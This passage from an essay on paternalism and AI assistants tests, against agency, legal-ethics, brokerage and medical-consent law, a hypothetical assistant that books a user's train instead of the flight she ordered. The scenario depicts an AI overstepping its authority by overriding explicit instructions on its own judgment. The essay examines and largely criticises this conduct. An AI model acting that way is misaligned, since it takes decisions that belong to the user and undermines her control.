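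In *Brave New World?* (2024), Sunstein applies this standard to AI. He proposes "choice engines", which ask people about themselves and their preferences and then recommend what to choose. A car buyer might describe her driving habits and values, and the engine would sort cars into Good, Better and Best, or name one as "Best For You" and show her the others if she asked. An engine that only offers a menu need not be paternalistic. One that adds extra clicks and "are you sure?" messages is moderately paternalistic, and one that forbids every option but its favourite is highly paternalistic. This scale measures how hard it is to choose something else, so Dana's assistant would score low on it, even though it buys the ticket, while a choice engine would only recommend one.

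Personalized nudges have a stronger claim to correct only people's means, because a single default for everybody will push some people towards other people's goals. Sunstein cites evidence that even calorie labels affect people with good self-control more than the people they are meant to help. *AI-enhanced nudging in public policy* (2025) argues that AI could make nudges "more means paternalistic" by identifying what each person prefers, though it also predicts that governments will do this less effectively than companies and that their mistakes will have more serious consequences.

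Present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to the future, is the hardest case for the claim and the one Sunstein discusses most. In one study he cites, car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as equivalent to only 16 to 39 cents on the price of the car, though other studies he cites found that buyers paid close attention to fuel economy. If the buyers wanted to save money and overlooked fuel costs, a choice engine that favours efficient cars corrects their means. But the same purchases would make sense for someone who cares less about her life ten years from now. Sunstein recognizes this. He says that the charge of bias depends on treating a person as the same self over time, and he accepts that rational agents should add up the well-being of all their future selves. Many people would agree with him, but this is a view about what to care about, so the engine changes the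 ends of a buyer who rejects it.

His more recent paper *Liberal AI* (2026) argues that choice engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity while making up for missing information and bias. According to a reply, the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, the underlying idea is that AI knows better than the chooser what information she lacks, what her biases are and "what she'll want next year". Next year's wants do not belong on that list, because filling a gap in Dana's information helps her get what she wants now, while serving a want she will only acquire next year may get in the way of that.

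### What the flight is for

Suppose Dana orders the dawn flight because she has a meeting that afternoon and thinks flying will leave her time to rest. If the train would leave her more rested, switching her booking corrects her means. Now suppose she orders it because she loves leaving while the city is asleep and watching the sun rise above the clouds. The flight is then part of what she wants, so the train can't be a better way to get it. An assistant that books the train anyway is replacing her end, the adventure, with a different one, rest.

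A defender could treat the adventure as a means too, arguing that Dana really wants a good life and that the train contributes more to it. Like the claim that she really ordered a good journey, this argument proves too much. It also applies to the motorcyclist, whose wind-blown hair is presumably part of his idea of a good life. It would turn nearly all ends paternalism into means paternalism without making any of it easier to justify.

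A better approach is to consider what Dana would do if she learned that the flight did not serve her goal. If she chose the flight in order to be rested, she would drop it. If she would still fly, she had some other reason for wanting to, and an assistant that switches her to the train overrides that reason.

### The rational self inside the real one

This approach assumes that Dana has a settled goal to find. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden challenged a similar assumption in their 2016 paper *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*. When behavioural economists find that people choose inconsistently, they often treat the inconsistencies as errors and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and his co-authors argue that this method pictures a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences,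 trapped inside a psychological shell.

The picture fails in the cafeteria, because removing the influence of the food's position does not tell us which food a customer really prefers. Suppose she takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Position is a poor reason for choosing a food, so her choices seem to come from the shell. But she may like cake for its taste and fruit for her health, and never have decided how much taste to give up for health. More information and willpower would not make that decision for her. Thaler and Sunstein themselves wrote in 2003 that in many areas people lack "clear, stable, or well ordered preferences".

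Conly replies that most of this uncertainty concerns means, because people know what their goals are and are unsure only how to reach them. This is true of some goals, such as not being poor in old age. But nearly everyone wants health, pleasure, freedom and company, and wanting them all does not settle how to rank them. People work out the balance as they go along, through particular choices such as whether to eat a cake or an apple, and few ever have to choose between health and pleasure as such. Someone who had decided in advance how much pleasure to give up for health would not obviously be wiser.

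The economist Douglas Bernheim offers defenders a more modest position. He gives up the idea that everyone has true preferences waiting to be uncovered, but still thinks people make mistakes. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man who wants gin is about to drink a glass of petrol. We can tell that he is making a mistake without imagining his ideal self, because he misunderstands what is in the glass and would reliably choose gin over petrol if he understood. An assistant that intervened only in cases like this would have a good claim to be correcting means.

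It would also intervene much less often. Some harms build up through choices that a person fully understands. Dana loses a morning to one dawn flight, while forty a year might damage her health, but no single booking puts her health at risk, so none of the bookings is a mistake by Bernheim's test. The assistant can add up the flights and show her the total, which is simpler than bringing back the ideal self. If she then cuts down, she has corrected her own means. If she doesn't, it becomes harder to say that she would have wanted to.

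Defenders could also rely on what Rawls called primary goods, such as income and liberty, which are useful for almost any plan of life. A government designing one pension scheme for millions of people may have little other basis for its choices. But a personal assistant that used primary goods this way would lose its main appeal, which is that it acts on what a particular person would want.

### Two reasonable versions of Dana

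It might seem that an ideal Dana must at least have a definite view about tomorrow's journey. The following example shows why she might not. Suppose that only rest and adventure matter to her, and that she scores each option out of ten on both. Two idealized versions of her agree on every score:

| | Rest | Adventure | Total if rest counts for 60% | Total if adventure counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
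| Dawn flight | 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| Noon train | 8 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

One version is Dana on the evening before she travels. She has slept well all week, knows both timetables and has an hour to think. She can vividly imagine the four o'clock alarm, so she gives rest 60 per cent of the weight and chooses the train. The other version is Dana a month later, who has made the journey by both train and plane and remembers both trips accurately. She got over her tiredness in a day but still thinks about the sunrise, so she gives adventure 60 per cent and chooses the flight.

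Both versions of Dana are informed, rested and free of errors in reasoning. They differ in how much weight they give to rest and adventure, and no fact about the journey determines which weighting is right. If the developer compromises by weighting the two equally, the flight and the train tie at 5.5. Any other weighting favours one version over the other, and the developer has to choose that weighting.

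So when we assumed that the assistant's prediction was correct, we could only have meant correct for one version of Dana. The assistant may know exactly what she would choose the evening before and still not know whether to follow that version of her.

The same problem arises when much more is at stake. The sociologist Loïc Wacquant found that professional boxers in Chicago knew the business exploited them and kept boxing anyway. An ideally rational boxer who did not yet know his own tastes might want the sport banned, to protect himself from brain damage. Or he might want to keep the option open in case he turned out to love boxing, since he could always decline to fight. Neither preference involves a mistake in reasoning, so someone who picks one on the boxer's behalf is ranking safety against freedom for him.

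Dana could break the tie herself. Ben-Moshe mentions John Davis's proposal that when a patient's earlier and later wishes conflict, others should respect any third preference the patient has about how to resolve the conflict. This works well for Dana if she actually has such a preference. She might say that she plans her travel for the memories, or that she is sick of being tired. But if the assistant has to predict which ideal Dana an ideal Dana would choose to follow, it has to choose the conditions for that prediction too, which raises the same problem again.

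She might also say that she doesn't care and would rather not be asked. Sunstein argues that people choose whether to choose, and that respecting a wish not to choose is the opposite of paternalism. That seems right, provided the wish is hers and not another prediction of what she wants.

### Whether she could come to agree

On Ben-Moshe's account of internal paternalism, which appeals to a person's own true or ideal self, the assistant can correct her ends as well as her means. Ben-Moshe classifies this as a kind of strong paternalism, since it treats the person's current values as mistaken. But it keeps the appeal of weak paternalism, because the standard still comes from her. Ben-Moshe therefore suggests that we might classify paternalism by where the standard comes from instead of by whether it corrects means or ends. Weak paternalism would then be the special case in which a person's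 current self already is her ideal self.

A standard can come from a person's own idealized values and still fail Ben-Moshe's further test, which requires that she could come to accept its authority by deliberating. She might accept it only after a nonrational conversion or, in Ben-Moshe's example, a blow to the head with a hammer. An assistant that acted on such a standard would be imposing something almost as foreign to her as society's values.

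The test doesn't help much with Dana, because she could talk herself into either the train or the flight in a few minutes, without a blow to the head. Looking for the most coherent version of her doesn't help either. Ben-Moshe imagines a Jehovah's Witness who says that he most values obeying God, even if refusing blood kills him, and also that he most values seeing his daughter graduate. The conflict is a good reason to talk to him, but it shows only that one of his priorities has to give way, not which one.

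Ben-Moshe also limits how long anyone may keep appealing to an ideal self. If Mr. R., the paralysed rider, has discussed his situation over an extended period and still wants to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really wants. Insisting otherwise could be "mere bluff". The assistant should concede quickly when the choice is about a train ticket. Once it has mentioned the lost sleep and Dana has ordered the flight again, it has little basis for claiming that she would agree if she thought about it.

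### An assistant built to promote flourishing

*Positive Alignment*, a paper by researchers from institutions including Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, partly because satisfying preferences can work against people's deeper goals, as when a user prefers flattery to the truth. The paper groups theories of the good life into four families, which identify it with happiness, satisfied desires (including informed ones), a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them, or the exercise of virtues such as courage and practical wisdom. On this view, an assistant should draw on all four, so what Dana would want on reflection is only part of what matters.

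If every reasonable version of Dana would choose the flight, an assistant that acts on idealized preferences has no reason to book the train. But an assistant that counts health as good for her, whatever she thinks of it, still has a reason, and if it books the train for that reason, it corrects her ends.

*Positive Alignment* tries to prevent this by leaving the goals to users. It compares the assistant to a doctor or lawyer whose client benefits from expert judgment but keeps the final choice, and calls this "scaffolded autonomy". It also distinguishes guidance that users authorize, which brings their immediate actions into line with their higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. A user who just wants her instructions followed should be able to have that. Unlike Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal does not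 assume that people's flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint, so it is compatible with both versions of Dana.

An assistant that promotes flourishing with Dana's consent may therefore leave more to her than one that extrapolates her preferences without asking. How much it leaves to her depends largely on how specific her consent is. She sets the goal herself if she asks for help getting more sleep, but if she ticks a box marked "help me flourish", whoever wrote the software decides most of what that means. *Positive Alignment* also allows that standards attached to a role may override preferences in some circumstances, and a user who accepted the comparison with a doctor might not expect that.

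### Which corrections change her ends

An extrapolation corrects only a person's means if it leaves her goals and her ranking of them unchanged. Supplying a missing fact or correcting a calculation usually leaves both unchanged, as does helping her stick to a settled ranking when anger or temptation pulls her away from it. Dworkin distinguishes mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. Weakness of will doesn't clearly fit either category, since a weak-willed person may be right about both, but correcting it leaves her ends unchanged. Giving her values that she would hold only after further reflection changes her ends, even if she would later be glad of it.

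Much extrapolation corrects neither a person's means nor her ends. Dana had not settled how much her rest matters compared with her adventure, or whether the assistant should follow her view from the evening before or from a month later. When the assistant decides these questions, it replaces none of her goals and finds no better means to them. It gives her a priority she did not have, which belongs with ends paternalism unless she asked for it, even though the decision can look like a technical detail.

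Even the phrase "informed and rested" mixes correcting means with correcting ends. Information about the timetable helps Dana pursue the goals she has. Sleep would help her read the timetable correctly, but it might also change how much she wants an adventure. The prediction alone that she would choose the train does not separate these effects. A developer who wants an assistant to correct only means would have to make it identify which of Dana's existing goals the train serves better, and ask her whenever another goal favours the flight and she has not said which matters more.

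## What agents, lawyers and brokers may decide for the people they act for

People handled other people's money and signed in their names long before software could, so the law has had to work out how much someone who takes such a job may decide. If Dana had hired a person to book her travel, he would be her agent. Whether he could put her on the noon train would depend mainly on what she had told him, and much less on whether the train was good for her.

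### What an agent takes on

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the general principles of American agency law. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. A person is another's agent when both agree that he will act on her behalf and subject to her control. Someone who acts for her benefit but outside her control is not her agent.

An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within his authority and follow her lawful instructions, including unwise ones. The duty of loyalty mainly addresses what the legal scholar Sitkoff (2013) describes as the underlying concern, the risk that an agent will favour his own interests over the principal's. Its more detailed rules forbid an agent to take benefits from third parties, compete with the principal or use her property for his own purposes. A paternalist might argue that loyalty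 justifies booking the train against Dana's instructions if the train is better for her. But her assistant gains nothing from the booking, so it can be entirely loyal and still breach its duty to follow her instructions.

An agent has actual authority to do something if, when he does it, he reasonably believes that the principal "wishes the agent so to act". The principal might like the result of an act without wishing the agent to perform it, as Dana might with the train. The agent's belief must also fit the principal's "manifestations" to him, meaning what she has conveyed by words or conduct, so a forecast based on how similar travellers behave would not be enough.

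Agents still need some discretion because, as Sitkoff points out, a principal can rarely say in advance what to do in every situation. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, quotes the rule for situations the principal didn't address. An agent may do what the principal's words or conduct imply, along with anything "necessary or incidental" to her objectives as he reasonably understands them. An agent who has to drive a package across the country may therefore buy petrol, and someone hired to buy rare books may sign the purchase contract. But if the seller bullied the buyer at school and adds a clause that sends any claims about the bullying to arbitration, the agent has no authority to accept the clause, because nobody would think that a request to buy books covered it.

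The rule makes it hard to claim that Dana really ordered a good journey and that the train was incidental. An agent's understanding of the principal's objectives must be consistent with what she has conveyed, and if he knows what she meant by an instruction, he cannot replace her meaning with a more sensible one. He may rely on a reasonable person's reading only when he doesn't know what she meant. The agent therefore uses her words as evidence of what she has asked for, and once he knows what that is, he must treat it as a command.

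The law lets an agent act on a prediction of what the principal would want, but mostly as a reason not to proceed. The agent's authority ends if circumstances arise from which he should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the act. If a timetable change means the flight Dana asked for would make her miss her morning meeting, her agent should not buy it, but he isn't automatically entitled to buy a train ticket instead. He could do so only if she had conveyed a broader instruction, such as to get her to the meeting somehow.

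### Helping someone who has not asked

Sometimes a person looks after another's affairs without being appointed, for example by repairing an absent owner's dilapidated house. Legal systems descended from Roman law call this *negotiorum gestio* and have special rules for it. Under the German Civil Code's *Agency without specific authorisation*, the helper must act as the other person's interests require, in view of her "real or presumed will". He can recover his expenses if taking over the matter served her interest and matched her actual or presumed will. If he should have realised that she would not want his help, he is liable for any resulting damage, even if he did the work carefully.

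The helper must also tell her as soon as he can, and wait for her decision unless waiting would be dangerous. He may therefore rely on her presumed will only until she can decide for herself. The Code disregards her opposition in two situations, when she would otherwise fail to perform on time a duty in the public interest or a legal duty to support someone, and neither depends on the helper believing that she is mistaken about her own good.

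The Nuremberg local court (AG Nürnberg) applied these rules to a runaway dog in *Keine Geschäftsführung ohne Auftrag bei aufwendiger Operation eines Hundes* (2020). The dog escaped in January 2019, and the next month a court appointed a guardian to manage all the owner's affairs. In late June an animal welfare association paid a vet to sedate the dog so that people could catch it. It then paid to have an injured paw treated and, some weeks later, a kidney removed. The association sued the owner for about €3,460, arguing that the operation had saved the dog's life and that the owner was wealthy and had always spent generously on animals.

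The association recovered nothing. The judge accepted that the kidney operation might have been necessary to save the dog, but it took place at least three weeks after the capture, so the association had time to ask the owner or her guardian, who had the right to decide. The judge also doubted that the owner would have agreed to spend thousands of euros on a dog that was at least fifteen years old and had been missing for almost six months, so the association had not established her presumed will. The case concerned who should pay, not whether the association had treated the owner badly. But it shows that a plausible guess about a person's wishes, even when backed by her past generosity, does not remove the duty to ask.

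Jansen (2012), in *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, explains that the institution began with duties among closely connected Romans and that later lawyers increasingly associated it with emergencies. On this later view, people don't have to tolerate interventions in their affairs that are useful but not strictly necessary. Some economists interpret the rules as a hypothetical contract that the two people would have made had it been practical to reach an agreement. That justification is weak for an assistant that can message Dana in a second.

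Other legal systems are more restrictive. Jansen reports that Austrian law starts from the principle that intervening in someone else's affairs is normally unlawful, and that the common law of countries such as England offers comparable remedies only in very specific circumstances. *Negotiorum gestio a civilian concept in the common law* disputes this account of English law. Although English judges often call such helpers "officious" and refuse their claims, it argues that English law has its own version of *negotiorum gestio*, which lets some helpers recover their expenses and losses.

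An appointment also changes who bears the risk of an honest mistake. An appointed agent has authority if his belief about the principal's wishes is reasonable, even if it is wrong. Some writers wanted to treat uninvited helpers similarly, by reimbursing those who misjudged the other person's interests without being negligent. According to Jansen, this proposal has never won acceptance. A person who appoints an agent accepts some risk that he will misunderstand her wishes, but she doesn't agree to let him overrule them.

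### Lawyers, and who decides what a case is for

A lawyer is a harder case than a travel agent, because clients hire lawyers largely for their judgment. Professional rules divide decisions roughly as defenders of means paternalism would. Under the model rule in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), a lawyer must follow the client's decisions about the objectives of the case and consult her about the means. The client also decides whether to settle. In a criminal case, she decides how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify.

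Under the rule, lawyers and clients share decisions about means. According to the comments in the Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct's *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer*, clients normally defer to lawyers on technical and tactical matters, while lawyers usually defer to clients on how much to spend and how far to spare other people harm. The comments don't prescribe who prevails when they disagree, but the lawyer should look for a solution both can accept. If that fails, the lawyer may withdraw over a fundamental disagreement, or the client may dismiss the lawyer.

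The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jones v. Barnes* (1983) concerned a disagreement about means. After a jury convicted David Barnes of a knifepoint robbery, the state appointed a lawyer, Michael Melinger, for his appeal. Barnes sent Melinger a list of arguments to make, but Melinger rejected most of them. He then listed seven points he was considering, invited Barnes to comment and concentrated on three in his brief. He also gave the court a brief that Barnes had written. Barnes lost the appeal and later complained that Melinger had left out arguments he wanted.

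The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the defendant. A defendant has the final say on fundamental decisions, including whether to appeal, but the Constitution does not require an appointed lawyer to raise every reasonable argument the client wants. Chief Justice Burger wrote that weak arguments bury strong ones, particularly when a court allows as little as fifteen minutes for oral argument.

Justice Blackmun agreed with the result in *Jones v. Barnes* but thought a lawyer should, as a matter of ethics, give his best advice and then let the client choose among the reasonable arguments. Justice Brennan went further in a dissent that Justice Marshall joined. He thought a lawyer who refuses to raise a reasonable argument, after the client has heard his advice and insisted, is hardly providing the "assistance" the Constitution promises. The case therefore shows what the Constitution allows, but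 not all the judges who agreed on that thought Melinger's approach was right.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the lawyer and the client disagreed about the goal of the defense. Louisiana charged Robert McCoy with murdering his estranged wife's mother, stepfather and son. McCoy insisted that he had been out of the state and that corrupt police had killed them. His lawyer, Larry English, thought that the evidence was overwhelming and that admitting the killings offered the best chance of avoiding a death sentence. McCoy objected repeatedly, but the judge let English tell the jury that McCoy had committed the three murders. McCoy testified that he was innocent. The jury convicted him and returned three death verdicts.

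The U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to order a new trial. English could reasonably think that admitting McCoy's guilt was the best way to save his life, but McCoy was entitled to want something else. Justice Ginsburg wrote that a defendant might care most about not admitting that he killed members of his family, or might prefer a small chance of acquittal to life in prison. She quoted an earlier decision's remark that "an assistant, however expert, is still an assistant". McCoy did not have to show that English's strategy had harmed him, because the wrong was complete once the trial court let English make a decision that belonged to McCoy.

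Under the Court's ruling, once a client makes it plain that he wants to maintain his innocence, that is the objective, even if the lawyer thinks a sensible person would want something different. The lawyer can't replace it with a more general one, such as staying alive. This rules out the argument that English was only choosing the means, since McCoy presumably wanted to stay alive and insisting on an improbable alibi was a poor way to do it. That argument resembles the assistant's claim that Dana really wanted a good journey.

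The division between objectives and means does little to justify the assistant's decision to book a train, even if Dana orders the flight only as a means of arriving rested. Melinger's freedom to choose arguments depended on his skill at persuading judges and on judges' limited time. Neither consideration applies to a ticket that Dana is paying for and will use herself. Melinger also wrote to Barnes before he filed the brief, whereas Dana hears about the train after her assistant has booked it.

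### Brokers, and the difference between choosing and timing

Stockbrokers have much less freedom than lawyers. FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, requires written permission before a broker may use discretion in a customer's account. Under FINRA's *Discretionary Accounts*, the permission must name the person who will use that discretion, and the firm must accept the account in writing. The firm must also approve each discretionary order promptly and review the account often to catch trading that is excessive for the customer's resources.

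As an exception, a broker whose customer orders a definite amount of a particular security may decide when during the day to buy it and at what price. This permission ends at the close of the business day unless the customer signs and dates a written extension. Applied to travel, the exception would let an assistant wait for the fare for the dawn flight to fall, but Dana would still choose between the flight and the train, much as the customer chooses the security.

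FINRA also has an exception that works like an opt-out nudge. In certain situations, such as a merger of funds, a firm may move customers in bulk from one money market fund to another unless they object. It must first send each customer a comparison of the fees and investment objectives, then wait at least thirty days. So silence can count as agreement, but only for a narrow class of changes and only after the customer has had time to refuse. Dana, by contrast, gets her message after the booking, when she can only reverse it.

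These rules are partly a response to self-interest. Brokers have traditionally earned commissions on trades, which gives them a reason to trade too much. That motive is absent in Dana's case, but every broker needs written permission, even one who sincerely expects the customer to be grateful.

### Applying agency law to software

Dana's assistant may not be an agent in the legal sense. Agency requires the agent's consent, and American lawyers have generally treated a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. An agent's duties would then have to fall on someone else, most plausibly the company that runs the assistant, or apply only by analogy.

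In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify problems with AI systems that carry out tasks for people, including how much discretion the systems have, whether they are loyal, and what information they have that the user lacks. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as monitoring and incentives, will work well for systems that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions are hard to interpret. Version C illustrates the difficulty with monitoring, because Dana could check every booking for a year without discovering that her orders made no difference.

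Much of the discussion of AI and agency concerns loyalty. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), for example, proposes that assistants should owe users the duties of a fiduciary. A duty of loyalty would forbid an assistant to choose the train because the railway paid its developer a commission, but would not obviously forbid it to make the same choice for Dana's sake. To forbid that as well, the law would also have to impose an agent's separate duty to follow instructions.

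Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are a poor way to represent what people value, and that developers should instead align an AI system with the normative standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. The people the system affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A developer would then ask what a good assistant may do with an order it thinks is mistaken. The answer could be to advise and then obey, however accurate the assistant's predictions become. This avoids the main weakness of the evidential model, in which Dana's order counts for less as the assistant learns more about her.

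An AI assistant does not have one settled role. Dana's assistant has some freedom over tactics if it is like a lawyer, but almost none if it is like a broker. Even within a long-established profession, Burger and Blackmun disagreed about who should choose the arguments in an appeal. The proposal is to negotiate standards for the new role, but who takes part matters a good deal. Companies might prefer a role with wide discretion, and users might accept it without noticing what they had given up.

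### How the rules treat the four bookings

The table treats the assistant as if it were a person bound by each set of rules. For the broker, two securities replace the two tickets.

| Version | A human agent | A broker |
|---|---|---|
| A: she orders the flight | Breaks the duty to follow instructions | Makes an unauthorized trade |
| B: she has not considered the matter | Needs a reasonable belief that she wants him to book without asking | Needs her written permission |
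| C: she orders the train | Does nothing wrong | Does nothing wrong |
| D: she has told him to do what she would want on reflection | Has authority until she withdraws it | Has authority if the permission is in writing and the firm has accepted it |

In version A, the free refund might leave Dana with no money to claim, but it doesn't turn disobedience into obedience.

In version B, whether the assistant may buy the ticket depends on what Dana has conveyed to it. If she connected her bank account after reading that the assistant buys tickets for trips in her calendar, it could reasonably believe that she wants it to do so. If she connected the account to pay for bookings she orders, the assistant is closer to the uninvited helper in German law, who has to wait for an answer when waiting is safe. The assistant would be waiting if it reserved a seat and let the reservation lapse unless Dana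 confirmed it. A defender might say that buying a refundable ticket is also a way of waiting, since Dana can still decide, but if she never reads the message, she has bought a train ticket.

A human agent in version C would be legally safe because he carried out a lawful instruction, and under agency law it doesn't matter whether he would have carried out a different one. Shiffrin and Groll both have grounds for calling this version paternalistic. Dana could dismiss the agent if she discovered that he was checking her orders against his own predictions, but she would have no complaint about the booking itself.

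### How much a person can authorize in advance

Dana's instruction in version D is unusually broad. Agency law allows broad authority, and has to, because nobody can foresee everything. The Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct likewise let a client authorize specific action at the start of a case. The lawyer then does not have to consult the client about it again unless circumstances change materially.

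The law is stricter when the agent's loyalty is at stake. According to the American Law Institute, a principal can agree to let her agent do something otherwise disloyal, such as take a commission from a seller. But her consent must cover a specific act, or a specified type of act that she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. The agent must also deal with her in good faith and disclose the facts that would affect her judgment. An instruction to "do what I would want on reflection" would therefore not permit Dana's assistant to accept money from the railway, even if the assistant was sure she wouldn't mind.

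A second limit is that a principal can end an agent's authority at any time by telling him so, "notwithstanding any agreement" between them. The main exceptions involve powers that protect someone else, such as a lender's power over property the borrower has put up as security. There is no general exception for a person who wants protection from her own later decisions. She can make a written arrangement that continues if she loses the capacity to decide, but while she is competent she can still change her mind and end an ordinary agent's authority. If Odysseus's men had been his agents, their authority to sail on would have ended when he ordered them to stop, unless the Sirens' song had left him incapable of deciding.

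This answers version D more clearly than Groll's account does. If Dana later orders the flight, her agent has a new lawful instruction, and the old one does not entitle him to ignore it. Her standing instruction can still apply to other journeys. She could also ask the assistant to wait an hour before buying any dawn flight and then check with her again, which would delay the purchase but leave the decision to her.

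The rule has a drawback, because some people have good reasons to limit their own later choices. A person who gambles might want a friend to hold her savings and ignore her when she asks for them back, but the law of agency gives the friend no authority to refuse. For Dana, it seems better to let her change her mind, because an occasional tiring flight is a small loss compared with having to argue with her own software about which of her orders counts.

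An instruction can also be broad in the standard it leaves the assistant to apply, and the rules for agents deal with this less well. A customer who gives her broker discretion leaves many trades to him, but she may tell him that she wants a steady income and little risk. Dana's instruction could cover a single journey and still leave the assistant to decide what "on reflection" means. If it doesn't know whether she meant her view the evening before or a month later, under agency law it should adopt the meaning a reasonable person would draw from the context. Often there will be no such meaning. The assistant then has no instruction on the point that determines the booking, and the sensible course is to ask her.

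An authorization that Dana accepted by ticking a box in the terms of service is weaker still. The terms may let the assistant "optimize" her bookings, but its authority depends on what it can reasonably believe she wants. Most people tick such boxes without reading the terms, so her tick is poor evidence that she wants the assistant to replace her orders.

### Whether the law identifies paternalism or only what works

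Practical convenience could explain many of these rules. Judges can check whether a customer signed a form, but not whether an agent meant well. A rule that let agents disobey unwise instructions would also help dishonest agents, who could always claim to have been protecting the principal. Someone who thinks taking over a decision is harmless when the prediction is correct could therefore accept all these rules as safeguards against error and fraud. On that view, the reasons for the rules would weaken as assistants became more accurate and easier to audit.

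Not all of the judges' reasons fit that explanation. Burger's argument in Barnes's case was practical, since he thought lawyers win more appeals if they choose the arguments. In McCoy's case, the majority treated the defendant's control of his defence as worth protecting whether or not it reduced wrongful convictions. It did not base its decision on the risk that lawyers will misjudge what their clients care about, or suggest that a more accurate lawyer would have been entitled to confess for McCoy. A sceptic can still reply that the rule may do the most good in the long run, because lawyers sometimes make that mistake.

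Even so, breaking these rules is different from acting paternalistically. The rules determine who may make a decision, and someone else's reasons for making it mostly don't matter. A broker who makes unauthorized trades to earn commissions is not acting for the customer's good. And if Melinger had dropped an argument because he thought Barnes was incapable of judging his own case, he would have acted paternalistically by Quong's definition while staying within the law.

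They are therefore more useful to Shiffrin's account than to Quong's. Shiffrin leaves the boundary undrawn, but when one person appoints another, the terms of the appointment provide much of it, and the two can change it as they go along. Without an appointment, the boundary is harder to draw. German law can require a helper to wait for the owner's decision about her dog because property law already makes the dog hers, but no comparable body of law lists the personal choices that a friend, or an assistant with no instructions, should leave alone.

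## What doctors may decide, and software that predicts patients' choices

A woman in St. Paul, Minnesota, consulted a surgeon about her right ear. He found a polyp and probable bone disease and advised an operation, and she agreed after talking to her family doctor. Something had blocked the surgeon's view of her left ear, so he did not examine it thoroughly until she was under anaesthetic. It was in a worse state than the right ear, whose condition was less serious than he had expected. Her family doctor, who was there at her request, looked and agreed with the diagnosis. The surgeon then operated on the left ear instead.

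She sued him for assault and battery, claiming that the operation had badly damaged her hearing, and a jury awarded her $14,322.50. The trial judge thought this was too much and ordered a new trial, but he refused to dismiss her claim. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld both decisions. Justice Brown accepted that the surgeon had operated skilfully and that the operation was of a generally beneficial kind, but held that neither fact was a defence. A patient who weighs the risks and agrees to an operation authorizes the surgeon to act "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". People in other trades must carry out their contracts as agreed, and Brown saw no reason to treat surgeons differently.

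The surgeon also argued that he had meant no harm. Brown answered that a prosecutor must prove unlawful intent, but a patient who sues only has to show that the surgeon touched her without authority. The benefit of the operation and the surgeon's good faith could affect how much he had to pay her, but they could not replace her consent.

Brown made exceptions for emergencies. A surgeon may treat an unconscious accident victim, and may extend an operation if he discovers a condition that would endanger the patient's life or health if left untreated. But this surgeon had found the disease in a separate examination, and the patient had never had any trouble with her left ear, so a jury could conclude that he should have let her wake up and asked her. The family doctor's silence did not settle whether she had consented, because she had invited him to calm her nerves, not to make decisions for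 her.

In version A of Dana's case, she likewise agrees to one thing and gets another that a skilled helper thinks is better for her. Booking a train ticket involves no bodily contact, so she could not sue for battery, and unlike the patient, she can reverse what happened. But Brown's point about the limits of consent came from ordinary contracts and applies to bookings as well as operations.

### A doctor who knew what her patient would want

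Doctors now have to inform patients as well as get their agreement. Lords Kerr and Reed set out the rule for the United Kingdom in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). An adult of sound mind may decide which of the available treatments to have, and her doctor must take reasonable care to tell her about any material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in her position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The doctor need not discuss risks with a patient who does not want to hear about them, and may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm her health. He may also treat her without a discussion if she needs urgent care and cannot decide. But he must not withhold information just because she might make a choice he thinks is bad for her.

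Nadine Montgomery, who was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Women with diabetes have a 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention this, even though Montgomery had told her more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan thought that serious injury was very unlikely, and that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she did not think was in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck. He was short of oxygen during the delivery and has cerebral palsy.

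McLellan had correctly predicted that Montgomery would choose a caesarean if she knew the risk, and treated this as a reason not to tell her. The UK Supreme Court used the same prediction to decide the case for Montgomery. Montgomery had to show that she would have chosen a caesarean if she had known the risk, and McLellan had testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested one.

Dana's assistant, by contrast, uses its prediction to give her what she would want if she were informed. If McLellan had done the same and performed a caesarean without explaining why or asking, she would have satisfied Montgomery's informed preference but operated without consent, like the surgeon in St. Paul. Knowing what an informed patient would choose does not excuse a doctor from informing her and letting her choose.

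Lady Hale, who agreed with the other judges, added that the choice between a natural birth and a caesarean is partly about values. One woman might accept some risk to give birth naturally, while another might gladly give up that experience to avoid the risk. Medical training does not qualify a doctor to make that choice for either woman.

### When the patient cannot answer

An unconscious patient cannot have this conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the usual order of priority. If the patient left an advance directive, or instructions for such a situation, others should follow it. If she did not, a surrogate, often a relative, should use substituted judgment, which means trying to decide as she would have if she were able. If the surrogate knows too little about her to do that, or if she has never been competent,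 he should act in her best interests, which in practice often means general goods such as freedom from pain and the recovery of lost abilities.

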